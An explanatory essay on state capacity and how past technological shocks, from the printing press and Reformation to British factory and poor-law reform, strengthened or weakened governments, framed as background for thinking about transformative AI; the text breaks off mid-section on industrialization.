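# State capacity collapse during rapid technological shocks and lessons for transformative AI

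## What is state capacity, and what counts as its collapse?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, whatever those decisions are. A government with high capacity can count its population, collect the taxes it levies, staff its schools and courts, and make a large landowner or company obey the law. A government with low capacity may pass the same laws, only for people a day's travel from the capital to ignore them. Social scientists use the idea to explain why countries differ in economic growth, civil war and the quality of public services.

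New technology has changed this ability before. Printing, steam power and modern weapons altered what rulers could tax, know and enforce, and how their subjects and enemies could respond. Some states came out of such periods stronger, while others lost much of their power to tax or keep order. Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring a change of similar size, and whether it could weaken governments depends partly on what counts as weakening.

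State capacity has three parts. Fiscal capacity is the ability to assess and collect taxes. Administrative capacity is the ability to gather information, staff offices and deliver services. Enforcement capacity is the ability to make people, firms and officials obey the law. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, reach a similar division by asking what any modern state must do: keep out enemies, maintain order, run basic infrastructure and raise money. The parts depend on one another. A tax office needs records, trustworthy staff and a credible threat of punishment, and taxes pay the wages of clerks and police.

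*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) defines capacity more exactly, as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the result the government intended. If two governments adopt the same policy, the one with more capacity is more likely to get the result it wanted. Three resources strengthen the link: revenue, skilled officials and information about the country. Capacity in this sense does not depend on whether the policy is good, and a state can use the same registers and clerks to pay pensions or to organize deportations.

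### Power to decide and power to carry out

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout the country. Mann's example is the Red Queen from *Alice in Wonderland*, who can have anyone beheaded, provided the person is nearby. Her despotic power is unlimited, but she has little infrastructural power because her orders take effect only about as far as her guards can see.

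Many historical rulers had vast formal power but few means of reaching most of their subjects, like the Chinese emperor, who in theory owned all of China. Leaders of modern democracies, by contrast, cannot seize a rival's property on a whim, but their tax offices can take a share of workers' wages before the workers receive them. Mann notes that no state could do this before about 1850.

Mann sorts states into four types by whether their despotic and infrastructural powers are high or low. Feudal states are weak in both and govern through lords, clergy and towns that they do not control. Imperial states, such as Rome, have despotic power but little infrastructural power. Bureaucratic states, Mann's label for the capitalist democracies, have infrastructural power without despotic power, and authoritarian states have both. He suspected that despotism limits even authoritarian states, since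 neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

State capacity is another term for infrastructural power, a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. A government's form is therefore poor evidence of its capacity. A dictator's orders may stop reaching the provinces even though he keeps all his legal powers, and a state whose parliament tightly constrains its ministers may still be very effective at collecting taxes.

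### How researchers measure it, and how each measure misleads

Lindvall and Teorell define state capacity as a causal link. Nobody can observe a causal link, so researchers measure the resources that go into capacity or the results it produces, rather than capacity itself.

The usual starting point for measuring state capacity is tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. *Trust and Post-communist Policy Implementation*, a study of Poland, Russia and Ukraine, treats tax collection as a good test because it requires the state to reach into society and to draw on several resources, and on some public consent, at once. The share varies widely. In the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, it averaged 34.1% in 2024, according to OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific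 tax revenues in 2024* (2026) puts the average at 21.7% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 19.7% in Asia and the Pacific and, for 2023, 16.1% in Africa. OECD's *Tax revenue context* groups countries by income and puts rich countries a little above 30%, middle-income countries around 20% and poor countries well below that.

Across that whole range, the tax share is some indication of capacity. Among rich countries it is a much weaker one because, as Hanson and Sigman point out, a state that can tax heavily may choose not to. Switzerland collected 27.2% of GDP in 2024 and Italy 42.8%, but few people would conclude that Italian officials are 1.5 times as capable as Swiss ones. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to taxation. Ireland's fell from 27.7% in 2010 to 21.7% in 2024, largely because its recorded GDP jumped in 2015. Of the 13 OECD countries whose ratio fell in 2024, ten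 collected more tax than the year before, but their GDP grew faster.

The mix of taxes a government collects can indicate its capacity in ways that total revenue does not. A government can tax imports by posting a few officers at a port, but it needs records on millions of people to tax incomes. Hanson and Sigman therefore treat a high share of income taxes as a sign of administrative capacity and a high share of trade taxes as a sign of its absence. This distinguishes states that depend on customs revenue from those that don't, but it works badly for comparing states with higher capacity. Denmark raised 57.2% of its taxes from personal income in 2023 and Czechia only 9.7%, but Czechia raised another 45.5% from social security contributions, which also require detailed records of who earns what.

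Most studies measure the quality of officials with ratings by experts or business people. Hanson and Sigman use several such ratings but concede that an analyst may be grading a country's economy instead of its civil service. Kurtz and Schrank (2012) object more strongly in *Capturing State Strength* that a firm complaining of red tape may be describing a safety rule that inspectors enforce well, so a capable regulator can earn a bad score. They propose surveying officials themselves with a method that protects respondents. Researchers randomly split officials into two groups and show both the same short list of harmless statements. One group's list also includes a sensitive statement, such as knowing of colleagues who take payments for special treatment. Officials report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates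 the share who would admit to the sensitive statement.

Researchers use murder rates and other crime figures as a proxy for a state's ability to enforce the law. Soifer (2012), in *Measuring State Capacity in Contemporary Latin America*, accepts violent crime as an imperfect sign that a state cannot provide security, but distrusts official counts, including those of murders, because governments manipulate them. He prefers surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, though these are poorly suited to measuring murder. A more serious problem is that someone other than the state may be keeping the murder rate low, so a low rate can be mistaken for effective policing. Garzón-Vergara (2016) describes criminal groups that regulate killing where public authority is weak. Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, tested whether the dominance of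 a single prison gang turned drug trader, the Primeiro Comando da Capital, had pacified São Paulo's slums, and linked the gang's presence to a drop in violent crime.

The size of the untaxed economy can also indicate state capacity. *The Lay of the Land*, by Brambor et al., describes Soifer's measure of it as the share of people who work in the formal sector, where employers and the state keep records. A low share can mean that the tax office is weak, or that most people farm small plots or sell in street markets and the government has sensibly decided that taxing them isn't worth the effort. Unrecorded cash trade is also hard for both statisticians and tax collectors to measure.

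All of these measures have two problems. The first is circularity. A researcher who infers capacity from low crime cannot then use capacity to explain the low crime, which is why Lindvall and Teorell prefer to count resources. The second is that capacity is partly hidden until it is strained. Kurtz and Schrank note that an agency that does everything its government asks may be able to do much more, or nothing more, and an observer sees the limit only when demands exceed it. A country's record in calm years is therefore weak evidence of how it will cope with a shock.

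Researchers also disagree about whether capacity is one thing or several. Hanson and Sigman combined 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015 and looked for separate fiscal, administrative and coercive dimensions. Only the model with a single dimension gave stable results, which they take to mean that the parts rise and fall together. Kurtz and Schrank expect the parts to be weakly correlated, with states strong in some offices or regions and very weak in others. Soifer multiplies his scores for taxation, security and administration, so a high score on one cannot make up for a near-zero on another. The single-dimension result is suggestive, but many of the 21 indicators are expert ratings, which a country's general reputation could influence. The result also rests mostly on comparisons between countries, so it does not establish how quickly a sudden loss of revenue damages the police or the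 census within one country.

### Revenue as a product of four numbers

A simple identity shows why the same fall in revenue can mean very different things:

**revenue = GDP × taxable share × tax rate × share collected**

The taxable share is the part of the economy that is covered by tax law and on the books. The tax rate is the average rate on that part, and the share collected is the fraction of tax due that the government receives. In a hypothetical country with a GDP of 1,000, a taxable share of 80%, a tax rate of 40%, and a share collected of 90%, revenue is 288. A shock then cuts GDP to 800, drives business off the books until the taxable share is 60%, and disorganizes the tax office so that it collects only 70% of what is due. With the tax rate unchanged, revenue falls 53%, to 134.

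GDP fell by 20%, the taxable share by 25% and the collection rate by 22%. Because the identity multiplies these terms, the state lost more than half of its income. Raising the tax rate would help little. The government would need a rate of about 86% to bring its income back to 288, and more firms would have started hiding from the tax authority long before the rate got that high.

Suppose a second country starts out identical to the first but suffers no shock. Its voters choose a government that cuts the tax rate from 40% to 18.67%.

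| | Before | After the shock | After the tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Taxable share | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Tax rate | 40% | 40% | 18.67% |
| Share collected | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Revenue | 288 | 134 | 134 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 28.8% | 16.8% | 13.4% |

Both treasuries collect the same revenue. By the most popular measure of fiscal capacity, the country that cut its taxes looks weaker, although it could return to 288 by repealing one law, while the country that suffered the shock has to find the missing firms and rebuild its tax office to recover. The identity does not explain why any of the numbers changed, and a low taxable share may itself be a choice, if parliament has exempted farmers or churches.

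### Collapse, retreat, capture and transfer

Capacity collapse is a large loss of fiscal, administrative or enforcement capacity within a few years or decades, whether or not the state itself ends. Scholars of failed states use a much stricter definition. *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions* (Lambach, Johais and Bayer, 2020) counts a state as collapsed only if it has had no meaningful ability to make rules, control violence or collect taxes for at least six consecutive months, and finds 15 cases between 1960 and 2007. That definition suits Somalia, but it excludes Russia's fall in revenue in the 1990s, because the Russian state never ceased to function. It would also exclude most of what a technological shock is likely to do to a large, established government.

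A government that chooses to stop running railways or inspecting factories can look from outside as if its capacity has collapsed, even if it keeps the ability to start again. Soifer warns against confusing the two in Latin America, where many governments cut back their own role in the economy. Chile's state, for example, does comparatively little, but it operates almost everywhere in the country.

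However, a government's choice to give up a task does not by itself make this a retreat rather than a collapse. Lambach and colleagues cite earlier research on Somalia and Afghanistan, where rulers deliberately wrecked their own institutions so that no rival could use them. The test is whether the government could resume the task within a reasonable time, which becomes less likely as time passes. Sitaraman (2025) argues in *The Secular Decline of the American State* that state capacity is harder to build than to destroy, since a government can dismiss experts in a week but cannot quickly hire people with decades of experience. He dates the American decline from around the moon landings, which makes it slow erosion rather than collapse, although he thinks it has recently become more acute. His measure is also broader than capacity, because it includes how well the state provides things like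 healthcare and housing, which depends partly on what voters and politicians want.

State capture is private control over the making or enforcement of public rules. Mann saw that a state with great reach may still be a "mere instrument" of groups outside it. Lindvall and Teorell likewise distinguish capacity, the state's influence over society, from autonomy, its freedom from outside control. If a mining company writes the mining law and inspectors enforce it fully, the state has lost autonomy but kept its capacity. If the company bribes inspectors to ignore a law that parliament intended to be enforced, the state has lost capacity as well, because the government's decision no longer takes effect. Any account of a state's decline should therefore treat capture of lawmaking and capture of enforcement separately.

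Capacity can also move between levels of government or outside the state. A province may take over taxes that the capital used to collect, or a national government may hand powers to a body above it. The capital is then weaker, but people may pay as much tax and obey as many rules as before. OECD tax figures cover all levels of government, so a transfer from the capital to the regions does not change the national total. Who receives the capacity matters a great deal to the people concerned. An elected province that takes over policing differs from a gang that keeps order in a slum, even if the murder rate falls by the same amount.

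### Five routes from a technology to a state

A technological shock is a new technology, or the arrival of people who have it, that changes an economy or a balance of power faster than institutions adjust. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do almost all economically valuable work or change society as much as industrialization did, would be such a shock. A system's effect on society can differ from what its abilities suggest. It might be able to do most jobs years before firms and ministries reorganize to use it, and a less able system might still disrupt politics or war.

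A shock can affect a state through its tax base, costs, information, rivals and legitimacy. The tax base is the income, spending or property that a tax falls on. A new machine can ruin trades that used to pay taxes and create wealth that officials don't know how to assess, or it can enlarge the economy and concentrate production in a few big firms that are easy to tax. In the identity above, these effects change GDP and the taxable share.

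The identity includes revenue but not costs. A state whose revenue holds steady at 288 is still in trouble if new weapons double the price of an army, or if workers who have lost their trade need relief. Faster ways of sending orders, on the other hand, let a state govern more territory on the same budget.

The techniques that help a government gather information about its country usually spread to its rivals. Mann gives the example of writing, which began inside the Mesopotamian state as a way for temple storehouses to record who owned and owed what, and helped sustain the first empires. Once simpler alphabets appeared, around 1000 BC, traders, village priests and small city-states took up writing and came to rival the empires that had once monopolised it. States also use techniques developed elsewhere. The Soviet state relied on methods of accounting and surveillance much like those that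 Western companies had pioneered. A rival may be a foreign power, a company, a church or an armed band. Each can gain from the same invention as the state, so the invention's effect on the balance between them depends on who gains faster.

Legitimacy is the general belief that a government has the right to rule. Lindvall and Teorell keep it separate from capacity, since people who think a tax is fair will pay it with little pressure, which lets the state save its force for the rest. They draw on the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that penalties work when most people are already cooperating. Enforcement can therefore weaken quickly if cooperation falls. An office able to pursue 2% of taxpayers can go after every evader as long as only 2% evade. If a new medium or a sudden loss of livelihoods persuades 20% to stop paying, the same office, with the same staff and laws, can reach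 only one evader in ten.

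## Did printing weaken Europe's rulers?

Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first printing press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012). Prices kept falling long after the first drop. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for the London School of Economics, report that books became 1.7% cheaper each year for over a century, after allowing for differences in content and format. At that rate, prices fall by more than four-fifths in a hundred years.

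The Catholic Church welcomed the press at first and was one of its biggest early customers, ordering printed ordinances, devotional works and indulgences, which believers bought to shorten their time in purgatory. In 1517 the German friar Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses, and within a few years the same presses were spreading the Protestant Reformation, a revolt against the Church.

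Some people who expect AI to disrupt governments, including the economist Samuel Hammond, cite printing as a precedent. Cheap print helped spread the Reformation, which took much of the Church's land, income and staff. But in Germany, a large part of what the Church lost went to territorial princes, who emerged stronger.

### Did presses make cities Protestant?

Luther's early writings sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Reformers wrote pamphlets, usually about eight pages long, that were easy to hide and to read aloud to people who could not read. Carrying books overland was expensive and no copyright law prevented copying, so a text usually reached a new city when a printer there reprinted it. People in a city with a press could therefore get Luther's work more cheaply than people far from one.

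Rubin tested whether cities in western and central Europe that had a printing press by 1500 were more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with presses were less likely to convert. But printers settled where they could sell books, which often meant a city with a bishop or a university, and cities with bishops were slower to accept the Reformation. Rubin therefore controlled for city size, bishops, universities, trade links, political status and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. He then found that a press made a city 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. He found no statistically significant effect for 1530, when print should have mattered most.

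Controls cannot account for unrecorded factors, such as how many people in a city could read before printing arrived. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning a factor that affected whether a city got a press but should not have affected its religion in any other way. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and they kept the mix of metals in their type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz as they moved. Cities nearer Mainz were therefore more likely to have a press for reasons unrelated to their citizens' beliefs. Using only the variation in presses that came from distance, Rubin found much larger effects.

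| Extra likelihood that a city with a press was Protestant, in percentage points | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With controls only | not significant | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| With distance from Mainz as the instrument | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |

The published version, Rubin (2014), puts the effect at 29 percentage points or more by 1600. The direction of the effect is more secure than its size. Rubin explains the gap between the two rows by the Church's own demand for print: places where the Church was strong got presses early but converted late, which hid the effect in the simpler comparison. A gap that large could also mean that closeness to Mainz influenced religion by some other route. He checked for this and found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities were self-governing, had a bishop or grew quickly. In a different statistical model, however, the effect for 1600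 was negative, though not statistically significant. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, also finds that presses encouraged conversion, but it shares an author with the earlier study and also relies on instrumental variables.

The number of printers in a city mattered as well as the presence of a press. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a repost of a column by the economists Dittmar and Seabold, describes data on more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Dittmar and Seabold used the wording of long book titles to classify religious works as Protestant or Catholic. Cities with more printing firms just before the Reformation later produced more Protestant works, even after allowing for the size and mix of their earlier output. One additional firm cut a city's book prices by 25%, and printers who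 could no longer profit from the same books as their competitors looked for new material.

Lively cities might have had more competition among printers and turned Protestant anyway. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, therefore used the deaths of printers, which changed local competition for reasons unrelated to a city's religious leanings. They still found a relationship between competition and what printers published. Cities where Protestant ideas spread most were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and social welfare. Printing could therefore affect two governments differently, depending on whether one obedient printer or several rivals controlled the presses in their cities.

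Print supplied Protestant ideas and some of the popular pressure to convert, but in much of Germany the local lord decided whether his territory became Protestant. He had to weigh what he might gain against the risk that his Catholic overlord, the Holy Roman Emperor, would punish him. Cantoni (2012), in *Adopting a New Religion*, studied when each territory converted and found a pattern that fits lords watching their neighbours, since converting was less risky once a strong territory nearby had done it.

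### What the Church sold to rulers

The gain could be very large. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, explain it by treating the Church as a seller in two markets. It sold salvation to believers, who gave fees, tithes and time in return. It also sold legitimacy to rulers by endorsing their right to rule. In exchange, rulers protected the Church's teaching and granted it land, tax exemptions, monopoly rights and a share of political power.

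Before 1517, the Church was the only institution in western Europe that could give rulers religious endorsement, and it demanded a lot in return. It controlled about a third of the farmland in the duchy of Württemberg and about a quarter in the lordship of Ruppin. A ruler who quarrelled with the Church could lose its endorsement. In 1077 the emperor Henry IV stood barefoot in the snow at Canossa to persuade Pope Gregory VII to lift his excommunication. Rulers kept bargaining, and some passed laws to end the Church's tax exemptions, but they had no other church to turn to.

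Luther's movement gave rulers an alternative to the Catholic Church as a source of legitimacy. In the model, this reduces what rulers must concede for a church's endorsement in several ways. Protestant preachers cast doubt on Catholic teaching, which made a Catholic endorsement less convincing, and as believers left the Church, its endorsement could sway fewer people. Princes could also play the two churches off against each other. Protestants needed princes to protect them and were willing to concede a great deal. Catholics had less room to match the offer, because giving up their claims would have meant changing doctrine, and a church loses authority when it changes doctrine to win support.

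Protestant theologians made concessions to rulers in stages. They first wrote legal opinions that justified the seizure of monasteries, often by citing the Church's own canon law. They argued that a lord was the lay guardian of church property and could step in to stop its misuse. They wanted the proceeds to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief, with the lord keeping only what remained. Theologians advising the Schmalkaldic League, a military alliance of Protestant princes, drafted an agreement that reserved the confiscated land for the new churches. The rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg refused it, and the League never adopted it.

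Princes then took monastic wealth for themselves. The ruler of Hesse took 40% of the monastic wealth in his territory, and by 1565 monastery lands were bringing him 25,000 guilders a year, a seventh of the state's revenue. In Ruppin the ruler's share of the land rose from 21% to 39% over the sixteenth century. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer house for himself and another into a residence for his brother. Cantoni and colleagues found significant enrichment of the ruler in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories they examined. Princes could pay officials with this income, but much of it was rent, so a measure of fiscal capacity based on tax revenue would leave it out.

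To measure the change across Germany, the three economists collected the opening and closing dates of 3,094 monasteries. For each of more than 2,200 towns, they counted the monasteries open each year within 25 kilometres. The average number was steady until 1517. By 1600 it had fallen by more than two-thirds around towns whose lords had become Protestant, and by much less around towns whose lords had remained Catholic.

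### Did the money build administrations?

Taking a monastery's land makes a prince richer but does not necessarily make him better at governing. Cantoni and colleagues looked at the careers of university graduates and at what towns built for signs of a wider change.

University records show the careers of 5,102 of the 14,704 people who earned degrees at German universities between 1470 and 1550. Before the Reformation, about 57% of graduates took their first job in the Church. After 1517, that share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points more at universities that turned Protestant than at those that stayed Catholic. Theology made up about 10% of degrees before the Reformation, then dropped below 2% at Protestant universities. It also dipped at Catholic universities, but had recovered its old share by 1600.

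The evidence that these graduates went to work for the state is weaker. The share taking administrative jobs, such as notary or councillor, rose by about 5 percentage points more at Protestant universities. If real, that is a big increase from a base of only 10%. But a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight even if the Reformation had no effect, and only one of the three decades after 1520 shows a clear gap. The career records also stop in 1550, before princes had secure possession of the Church's property.

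Building records run to 1600 and show a clearer change. After allowing for earlier building patterns, Protestant territories started about 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than Catholic ones between 1550 and 1599, compared with an average of 2.2 before the Reformation. Palaces and administrative buildings account for much of the increase, while military and welfare buildings do not. A palace is poor evidence of state capacity, since a lord may build one with money he could have spent on clerks. Courts, town halls and customs houses are better evidence, and Protestant territories built more of these too.

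Protestant and Catholic territories may already have been developing differently before Luther, so Cantoni and colleagues tested for this in each dataset. Monastery numbers moved in parallel until 1517. Graduates had been moving away from church jobs for decades, but at the same pace in both groups of universities. Future Protestant territories, however, had put up more secular buildings than Catholic ones before 1510, so part of the later gap might be a return to normal. But the gap after 1550 was about twice as large as the early one, and it remained after controlling for each territory's earlier record.

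Three successions provide a further check, because they changed a territory's religion for reasons unrelated to its economy. Joachim I of Brandenburg made his son promise in writing to stay Catholic, but the son broke the promise after Joachim died in 1535. Duke Georg of Saxony died in 1539 before he could complete the paperwork to keep his duchy from his Protestant brother. Duke Ulrich of Württemberg became a Protestant in exile, recovered his duchy in 1534 with the help of a Protestant ally, and within about a year had taken a third of its farmland from the monasteries. In all three territories, monasteries closed faster and building shifted toward secular uses soon after the new ruler took power. Three cases are few, but they make it harder to argue that prosperity caused both the conversion and the building.

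### What the emperor lost

The Church lost the most power, and the Holy Roman Emperor lost some too. The Empire was a federation of partly independent territories, so no emperor had ever governed it closely. In 1521 Charles V outlawed Luther in the Edict of Worms, but the ruler of Saxony sheltered him. Like Mann's Red Queen, Charles could give orders, but they took effect only where his own people could carry them out.

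Princes who seized monasteries still had reason to fear the empire's highest court, the Reichskammergericht, where the Church sued to get its property back. A purge of the court's Protestant jurists threatened their claims to the property, and in 1530 the princes formed the Schmalkaldic League, in large part to defend what they had taken. An official League statement of 1540 dealt with property before doctrine. Some rulers remained cautious, including the Elector of Saxony, who waited until the court suspended its work in the 1540s before putting confiscated property under his own chancellery.

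Charles defeated the League in the war of 1546–47, but the settlement that followed effectively legalized the earlier seizures. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg gave each prince the right to decide the religion of his territory. The emperor's court had lost much of its power to enforce the law in a large part of the empire, and the princes had taken over functions of the church courts. Capacity had mostly moved from the emperor and the Church to about 18 newer authorities, which probably governed many of their subjects more closely than before.

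Print did not always favour princes. Between 1524 and 1526 peasants rose across most of Germany, partly in the name of reform. Luther refused to support them, and the lords put the rising down. Emperor Charles also had enemies besides the Protestants. Rubin notes that the Ottoman threat in central and eastern Europe pushed him and the pope into concessions, so the princes' success was partly due to a war unrelated to printing.

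The new religion did weaken governments where it spread among subjects while the ruler stayed Catholic. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555. William of Orange later drew on the new faith in a revolt that ended Spanish rule in the northern provinces. In France, Calvinist churches spread quickly in the 1550s, and the crown fought its Protestant subjects until a series of peace edicts late in the century. Whether the ruler joined the movement or tried to stop it explains the difference from Hesse or Württemberg more than the technology does.

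### England in the 1640s

Henry VIII of England broke with Rome in the 1530s, closed the monasteries and took their land. He and his successors sold most of it, largely to pay for wars, and by the seventeenth century the crown was again short of regular income and needed Parliament's consent for new taxes. The crown also controlled the press more tightly than the German princes had. A decree of 1637 required a licence for every book and limited the number of master printers. The Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, searched for illegal presses, and the royal court of Star Chamber punished offenders.

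This system broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber. Fewer than 1,000 titles survive from 1640, compared with about 4,000 from 1642, many of them political pamphlets or weekly newsbooks. Civil war began in August 1642. Parliament tried to restore licensing in 1643, with little success, and the poet John Milton attacked this in an unlicensed pamphlet, *Areopagitica*. In 1649 Parliament's side executed King Charles I. These events alone do not show that an uncontrolled press brought down the monarchy.

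The order of events counts against this. Charles had ruled without Parliament since 1629 and paid for his navy with ship money, a levy kings had traditionally imposed on coastal areas in emergencies. He extended it to the whole country in 1635. For three years the counties paid more than 90% of what he demanded, but they paid only about a fifth of his 1639 demand. In the revenue identity, the share collected collapsed while the size of the economy and the levy rate hardly changed. Local officials could not make people pay once so many refused together.

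The crown's shortage of money became fatal when a religious dispute led to war. In 1637 Charles tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, and the Scots rebelled. He could not afford an army strong enough to defeat them. In August 1640 they occupied Newcastle, and he had to call the Parliament that went on to dismantle his government. Press licensing was still in force throughout these events, so the crown's crisis caused licensing to collapse, and any effects of that collapse came later.

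Pamphlets still probably helped turn a dispute over taxes and worship into a war between large parts of the population. Scottish rebels smuggled pamphlets into England in 1639 and 1640 to argue that their quarrel was with the king's advisers. After 1641, printed reports of a Catholic rising in Ireland, many exaggerated, made compromise harder, and both sides used the press to recruit. The timing cannot show how much pamphlets contributed, because the Irish rising and a struggle over who should command the army happened in the same months.

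The state's later finances also make print an unlikely cause of fiscal collapse. Parliament faced the same flood of pamphlets as the king, yet it introduced an excise tax on goods in 1643 and regular assessments on the counties, and raised far more money than Charles had in peacetime. In 1695, during an expensive war with France, a later Parliament let press licensing lapse for good, and the government went on to collect more tax and borrow more cheaply than before. Fiscal capacity fell in one decade of free printing and grew in another, which suggests that consent to taxation mattered more than control of print.

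### Did Ottoman sultans keep print out?

Writers often treat the Ottoman Empire, which ruled much of southeastern Europe and the Middle East, as the opposite case, a government that avoided the dangers of print by suppressing it. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) points out that the Ottomans adopted gunpowder weapons quickly but waited almost three centuries after Gutenberg to approve printing in Turkish, then written in Arabic script. General hostility to new technology cannot explain both decisions.

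Their model assumes that a ruler wants to maximize revenue. Revenue depends on how much society produces and on the share that the ruler can collect, and the share depends on legitimacy:

**revenue = β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)**

S₀ is the surplus that society produces with existing technology, and β₀ is the basic share that the ruler collects. θ measures how freely people may use the new technology, from 1 (no use) to a maximum of θ* (unrestricted use). A higher θ always makes society richer. γ is the technology's effect on legitimacy. Wider use makes people more willing to pay if γ is positive and less willing if it is negative.

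Revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive, so when γ is negative, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. A ruler should permit every use of the technology if the peak lies beyond θ*, and none if it lies below 1. If the peak lies between 1 and θ*, he should allow uses up to the peak and forbid any beyond it. In a hypothetical example, the ruler collects 100 without printing, and unrestricted printing would double the surplus, so θ* is 2.

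| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue with free printing | Ruler's best policy | Revenue under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 148 | allow all uses | 148 |
| −0.8 | 90 | allow uses up to θ = 1.25 | 102 |
| −1.5 | 45 | allow none | 100 |

In the bottom row, the ruler forgoes a doubling of his country's wealth because his own revenue would fall by more than half. Coşgel and colleagues place the Ottomans among the rulers who restricted printing. The sultans relied on religious authorities to persuade people to obey and pay taxes, and printing threatened those authorities' influence. Firearms, by contrast, strengthened both the army and the sultan. European rulers had less to lose from print because they had developed other sources of legitimacy before Gutenberg. On this account, the Ottomans approved Turkish printing in 1729 because by then the sultans had also found other supporters,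 including local notables.

The model shows why a ruler might rationally suppress a useful invention, but the evidence that the sultans did so is thin. In the familiar story, Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* traces this story to André Thevet, a French friar who published it in 1584, about a century after the supposed first decree. Nobody has located an official document that confirms it. Thevet also wrote that the empire's Armenians copied all their books by hand, although an Armenian press had operated in Istanbul in the 1560s.

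The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support the claim that Ottoman sultans banned printing (her article's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*). She says early modern European scholars developed the story to explain what they saw as Ottoman inferiority. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long to print, because the question assumes that every society should have reacted to the press as Europe did.

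Even if no decree banned printing, sultans could have discouraged it in other ways, and scribes who lived by copying manuscripts and official papers had reason to oppose it. But few books appeared even after the government approved printing. According to Broadstreet, Ottoman presses published only 142 books between 1726 and 1838, while western printers had produced 30,000 different books by 1500. If suppression had been the main obstacle, output should have risen much more after approval. Weak demand and the scribes' opposition explain the low output at least as well, so the Ottoman record is poor evidence that a state can preserve its capacity by keeping a technology out. Later sultans also faced severe revenue shortages even though printed books were scarce.

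## Did industrialization overwhelm the governments where it began?

Between about 1750 and 1850, British manufacturers moved production out of homes and workshops into factories powered first by water and then by steam. American manufacturers followed, and by 1888 one modest Boston railroad employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government. In both countries, government took decades to deal with the injuries, disease and abuses of power that industrialization brought. But state capacity did not collapse in either country. Both governments kept collecting taxes, and much of what they failed to do was work that no earlier government had attempted.

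### Mills, parishes and towns

Parliament first legislated for factory children in 1802 but left enforcement to local visitors. The Factory Act of 1833 created inspectors who answered to the central government. It barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. The Act's text, as reproduced by The Victorian Web, let inspectors enter any working mill by day or night and make binding rules. But there were four inspectors for 4,000 mills, so an inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to cover his share. UK Parliament's history of the Act says that evasion was widespread.

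The inspectors also had little way of knowing a child's age. England had no civil register of births until 1837, so no nine-year-old could have had an official birth certificate before 1846. Churches kept baptism registers, but these had become less complete since about 1780. Parliament evidently expected cheating, since its *1833 Factories Act* includes a punishment for forging certificates.

Even so, the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the following years, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*. Mill owners had to provide two hours of schooling a day for each child under 13, which made children more expensive to employ. Newer machines may also have required fewer child workers, and some parents probably overstated their children's ages. Manufacturers had proposed the inspectors, according to The Peel Web, and a firm that obeyed the law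 had good reason to want its competitors inspected. In 1867, Parliament extended the rules beyond textiles, 65 years after its first attempt to regulate factories.

Poor relief came under strain earlier. Each parish, the smallest unit of local government, supported its own poor with a local property tax. The economic historian George Boyer estimates that relief cost 1.0% of GDP in 1748–50 and 2.7% at its peak. Factories were only part of the cause. In *Politics and Welfare*, Boyer shows that grain farmers laid off much of their workforce each winter and left the parish to support it. Farmers had a lot of political power, so other taxpayers partly subsidized their wage bills, a local form of state capture.

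The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into larger unions under a central commission. The reformers wanted people fit to work to receive help only inside a workhouse, where conditions were harsh enough to discourage them from applying. Around 1850, however, most of the working-age men receiving relief in three London parishes and six provincial towns were still getting it outside the workhouse, according to *Poor Law, New*. This was weak capacity by Lindvall and Teorell's definition, because the result differed from what the government intended. But helping them outside it may have been sensible, since a workhouse big enough for a normal year could not hold a mill town's unemployed during a slump.

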